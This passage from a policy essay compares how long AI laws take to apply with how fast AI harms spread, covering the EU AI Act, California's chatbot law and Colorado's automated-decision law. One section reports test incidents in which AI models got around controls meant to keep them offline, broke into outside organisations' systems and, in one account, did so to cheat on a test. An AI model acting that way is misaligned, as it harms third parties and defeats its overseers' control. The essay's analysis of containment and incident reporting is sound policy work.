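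| AI-assisted hacking | Proliferation | Anyone can obtain a model that completes attacks without help | How far open-weight models trail the frontier on simulated attacks | Early access for defenders, security requirements for hospitals and utilities, conditions on open releases |
| Biological misuse | Proliferation | Possibly one more group that wants to cause mass harm | How much a model helps a novice in controlled tests | Screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, testing before release |
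| Unfair hiring or benefits decisions | Integration | AI output usually settles the decision, and people have no real appeal | How often staff review or overturn the output, and error rates for different groups | Notice, explanation, correction of data, human review |
| Harm from a model still inside its developer | None of the three | One model with enough ability and access to reach outside systems | Internal test results, the model's access, and incidents | Standards for containment and monitoring, compulsory incident reports |

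National averages can be poor guides to these levels. If one state's benefits agency lets a single AI system close claims, the system may wrongly cut off thousands of people while the share of American firms using AI stays the same.

The level is most uncertain for biological misuse, because testers cannot safely let a novice complete the task to find out whether a model's help was enough.

### Misuse: seven months against 40

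The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force on August 1, 2024, about 40 months later. In cybersecurity, Barry estimates that open-weight models trail the most capable closed models by six to seven months. If a legislature began work when a closed model first demonstrated a hacking capability, and moved at the EU's pace, it would finish 33 or 34 months after anyone could download a model with that capability.

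Even that comparison makes the law look faster than it was, since most of the act's duties did not apply when it entered into force. The general date of application was August 2, 2026, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act. That was 64 months after the proposal. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products follow the rules, received their enforcement powers on the same day. But in practice, enforcement can begin only when member states have set up these authorities, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

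For a law that takes 40 months to be ready when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, lawmakers would have had to start work in July 2023. For a law that takes 64 months, they would have had to start in July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The EU did begin legislating before July 2021, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models were already in place when K3.1 Pro appeared. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the July 2026 amendments did not suspend those duties. But the EU was partly lucky. The Commission's original draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators could add them later because the bill was already moving through the legislature when ChatGPT changed their view of the problem.

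The 33-month deficit therefore applies to a legislature with no relevant law in place. Where developers of the most capable models already have a general duty to assess and reduce serious risks, that duty covers a new hacking capability as soon as it exists. However, European officials may struggle to enforce the duty against a company with no business in Europe, and fines will not delete published weights that people have already downloaded.

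### Chatbots: a fast law that started late

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect about 37 months later, on January 1, 2026. That total is almost as long as the EU's, but about 26 of those months passed before the bill was introduced. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code* dates the introduction to January 30, 2025. The legislature passed the bill that September, the governor signed it in October, and it took effect 11 months after its introduction.

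This rough estimate of spare time sets the harmful level at nearly 40% of American adults under 65 using generative AI. Usage had reached that level by August 2024, about 21 months after ChatGPT's release. A law that took 11 months to come into force, begun on the day of the release, would have had about ten months to spare. Legislators introduced the actual bill five months after usage reached the harmful level, so its spare time was −5 − 11, or −16 months. The 40% threshold is arbitrary and covers all generative AI, not only companions. A higher threshold would make the law look less late.

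A California legislator writing a bill in the winter of 2022 would have had to guess what to put in it, so it would be unfair to conclude that the state should have started then. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a company that knows a user is a minor to remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. Few people would have thought of that rule before hearing of children talking to a chatbot all evening.

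The law also requires companies to make clear that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. They may not let a chatbot talk to users unless they have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users in crisis to a hotline. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

These duties are much stronger for minors and people at risk of suicide than for an adult who slowly stops seeing friends. From July 1, 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports will not measure dependence, and the first will be due 55 months after ChatGPT's release.

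Other states have acted on a similar schedule. New York enacted a law on companion chatbots earlier in 2025 that defines them slightly more narrowly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

### Automated decisions: laws that keep moving

Integration is the slowest of the three processes, so legislators should have the most time to write laws on automated decisions. Legislators in Colorado and the EU started early, but both then postponed their rules.

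Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one of the first broad state laws on AI in May 2024. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state delayed the law's effective date from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, and that the law drew heavy criticism from industry and a challenge in federal court. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that senators introduced a replacement on May 1, 2026, and that Polis signed it 13 days later, so the original law never took effect.

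Colorado's 2024 law regulated "high-risk" AI systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that its replacement focuses on transparency and individual rights. The new law covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. An employer has to tell applicants that it uses such software. If the outcome is bad for an applicant, the employer has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can also correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

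These duties are scheduled to start on January 1, 2027, but in early December 2026 it was unclear when anyone could enforce them. Officials published draft rules on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies have at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general's department had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if it can be corrected.

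Elon Musk's company xAI has also sued. In June, LawFuel reported that a court order pausing enforcement of the old law also covered the new one. The pause was to last until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request to block the law, and xAI could file that request up to 28 days after the state finished its rules. So employers could have duties from January 1 that no official can yet enforce. If legal lead time is measured to the date of enforcement, Colorado's was still running more than 30 months after Polis signed the first law.

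The EU has also delayed its rules for high-risk AI. These rules cover, among other things, software that employers use to screen applicants and software that agencies use to decide who receives benefits. Companies originally had to comply from August 2, 2026. The amending regulation moved that date to December 2, 2027, and gave companies until August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

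The European Union gave two reasons for the delay. Standards organisations had not finished the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply, and some countries had not yet set up the authorities that would supervise those companies. Both reasons concern the slow pace of the institutions that put law into practice, rather than how fast employers are integrating AI.

Postponement also exempts more products. If a company puts a hiring tool on the European market before the new date, it can generally keep selling that tool without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A tool that went on sale in November 2027 could stay in use for years under the old rules. This makes entrenchment worse, since employers would keep building their procedures around tools that nobody had checked against the new standards.

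Nobody knows when AI output will usually settle hiring decisions at large employers. If that happens at the end of 2030, the EU's rules will have taken effect about three years earlier, down from more than four before the postponement. If some employers have already reached that point, the rules are already late for the people they reject. The Census Bureau's survey supports the later date for the average employer but not for the most automated ones.

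The definition in a law also affects how early it applies. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, California covers software only if it substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado also covers software that guides or assists a decision and affects the outcome. If a recruiter lets software rank 500 applicants and then reads only the top 20, Colorado's law would probably apply. California's rules might not, provided the recruiter understands the ranking, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Colorado's law therefore applies to employers at an earlier stage of integration.

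### Harm from a model that nobody outside has

Two disclosures in July 2026 described harm that occurred without diffusion in any of its meanings. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when some of them got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

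Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. The models involved included a research model that Anthropic did not plan to release and Mythos 5, which was still in pre-release testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

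Outside organisations suffered break-ins in both companies' incidents, although the companies explain them differently. OpenAI describes its models' behaviour as misaligned. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure, because the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open.

Adoption figures would miss these incidents because the research models had no customers. A count of proliferation would miss them too, because in each case the same single company had the model before and after the harm. Surveys of integration measure whether firms have reorganised around AI, but Hugging Face would have been just as exposed if it had never used an AI product. OpenAI and Anthropic had integrated AI into their own research, but two firms would not change any national figure.

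The spare-time formula also gives no useful answer if the clock starts at release, because a company may never release the model. If the clock starts at the first injury, the spare time is minus the full legal lead time. Lawmakers would have to start from a forecast, or from the company's internal test results, which outsiders usually cannot see.

Even the companies took a long time to notice. Some OpenAI staff saw signs of unauthorised activity in late May, but the managers who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know what those signs meant. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Anthropic found its April cases only in July. Anthropic could at first reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

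European law has a gap here, because the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. A duty to report serious incidents to a regulator, whether or not the model is for sale, would fill part of the gap. It could also help with misuse. OpenAI warned that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon be similarly capable, so a prompt report about an internal model could start the adaptation buffer before any product had the capability.

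### What shortens the legal lead time

| Law | Work begins | Duties begin | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general date of application | April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as hiring software | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI inside products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 88 |
| California SB 243 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 11 |
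| Colorado's replacement law | May 2026 | January 2027 | 8 |

The count for each law starts when it was formally proposed or introduced, so it leaves out earlier drafting. This matters most for Colorado, where legislators could pass the replacement in under two weeks because they had already debated the subject for two years. California's law was also much narrower than the EU's. A short bill about one kind of product doesn't need new technical standards or a new agency in every member country.

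The EU can also move quickly once a law exists. European data protection bodies gave their opinion on the draft amendments on January 20, 2026, and the final regulation was in force just over six months later. It postponed some duties and added a ban on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, which, according to the preamble, the widespread use of such systems had made necessary. The ban also applies to general image generators if such misuse is foreseeable and the company has no adequate safeguards. Lawmakers acted after many people had been hurt, but they did not need another five years because they were adding a paragraph to an existing list of prohibited practices.

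Standing powers shorten the process further, because an agency that can already inspect companies, demand information and order changes can respond to a new harm without waiting for a bill. Colorado's new law relies partly on such powers, since the attorney general will enforce it through the state's existing consumer protection act. But an agency also needs staff who understand the technology. The European authorities had legal powers from August 2026, but some of those authorities had not yet been set up.

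A legislature can also make existing liability law easier to apply. Colorado's new law creates no new right for individuals to sue, but it sets out how courts should divide blame between a tool's developer and the employer that used it when someone sues under existing discrimination law. That settles a question that could otherwise have taken years of appeals. But liability works only if victims know that someone has harmed them. An applicant whom software rejected in a second may never suspect it, which is why the duty to give notice matters. Similarly, the organisations in Anthropic's report could not have sued over break-ins they had not detected.

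For fast-moving misuse, the most promising approach is a rule that takes effect when a measurement passes a set level. The legislature passes the rule in advance, so the remaining lead time is the time it takes to make the measurement and notify people. Suppose a law requires extra security at hospitals and power companies once a government laboratory finds that any model can complete a certain simulated attack without help. If the test takes a month and the operators have three months to comply, the lead time is four months. A buffer of six to seven months would leave two or three months to spare, while a new law that took 40 months would be almost three years late.

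Such a rule works only as well as its measurement. Regulators have often measured the computation used to train a model, because a developer knows that amount before the model is finished. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out the company's practices for models that the EU AI Act covers, depends on legal thresholds of this kind. A threshold based on computation could also cover models that a company never releases. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, so a rule that covered one because of its size could have covered both. But better training methods would gradually undermine a fixed threshold, as they would have with the one in the US diffusion rule.

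A threshold based on dangerous abilities is closer to what matters, but it is also easier to get wrong. A tester who makes too little effort will underestimate what the model can do, and a company that tests its own model has a reason to make too little effort.

Companies can change their own practices faster than a legislature can pass a law. About a month after discovering the break-in, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, while it strengthened its security and monitoring. But the company alone decides when to pause and when to resume, and a competitor may not pause at all.

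### The cost of acting on a wrong forecast

If only a forecast leaves enough time, lawmakers have to act on forecasts, and some of those will be wrong. A simple calculation helps to show when this is worth the risk. Let c be the cost of an early rule, including the useful products it prevents. Let p be the chance that the forecast is right, D the damage if it is, and e the share of that damage the rule would prevent. The early rule is worth its cost if:

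p × e × D > c

Suppose a rule costs $150 million and would prevent a fifth of the damage from a forecast $10 billion disaster. If the forecast is right, the rule saves $2 billion, so it is worthwhile if the forecast has more than a 7.5% chance of being right. If the forecast damage were only $500 million, the rule would save $100 million even if the forecast were certain, which is less than the rule costs.

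Waiting can still be better if lawmakers would learn a lot in the meantime. Suppose a rule written today would prevent 20% of a harm, and one written a year later with better evidence would prevent 60% of the harm still to come. If a quarter of the harm happens during that year, the later rule prevents 60% of the remaining 75%, or 45% of the total. This roughly describes many ordinary harms from chatbots, which build up over time and which researchers can study as they happen. The example doesn't fit a single attack that could kill thousands of people, because all of the harm may happen at once.

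In practice, nobody knows these numbers well. Crenshaw complains that Colorado's officials published no estimate of what their rules would cost businesses. The Chamber of Commerce has an interest in the answer, but it is right to say that officials cannot weigh a cost they have not estimated. For biological weapons, p and D are uncertain, and experts disagree enormously about them.

The EU's AI Act gives some idea of what an early mistake costs. The original Act required every company that provides or uses AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology. The EU later found this unsuitable for many companies, and especially burdensome for small ones, so in 2026 it required companies only to take measures that support such understanding. Companies had already spent money meeting the stricter duty, but the mistake was modest and lawmakers could correct it. Colorado's businesses may similarly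 have prepared for a law that never took effect.

Other mistakes are harder to correct. A strict licensing system might drive small developers out of the market, and repealing it later would not bring them back. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments would need new powers for each new technology, and that a response to one risk would eventually expand their control over what people can build and publish permanently.

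Late rules carry a similar danger, because governments often respond to a disaster by taking more power than they would have sought before it. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite helped bring about the FBI's surveillance apparatus. A legislature that has a moderate law ready may be less likely to pass an extreme one in the week after an attack.

Some early rules impose little burden even if the forecast is wrong. Screening DNA orders also guards against people who never use AI, and incident reports are useful whatever the next incident is. A rule with a measured threshold adds little burden beyond the testing if no model reaches the threshold. The main risk is that the threshold is set too high. A dangerous model could then spread without triggering the rule, while hospitals and power companies assumed that they would be warned.
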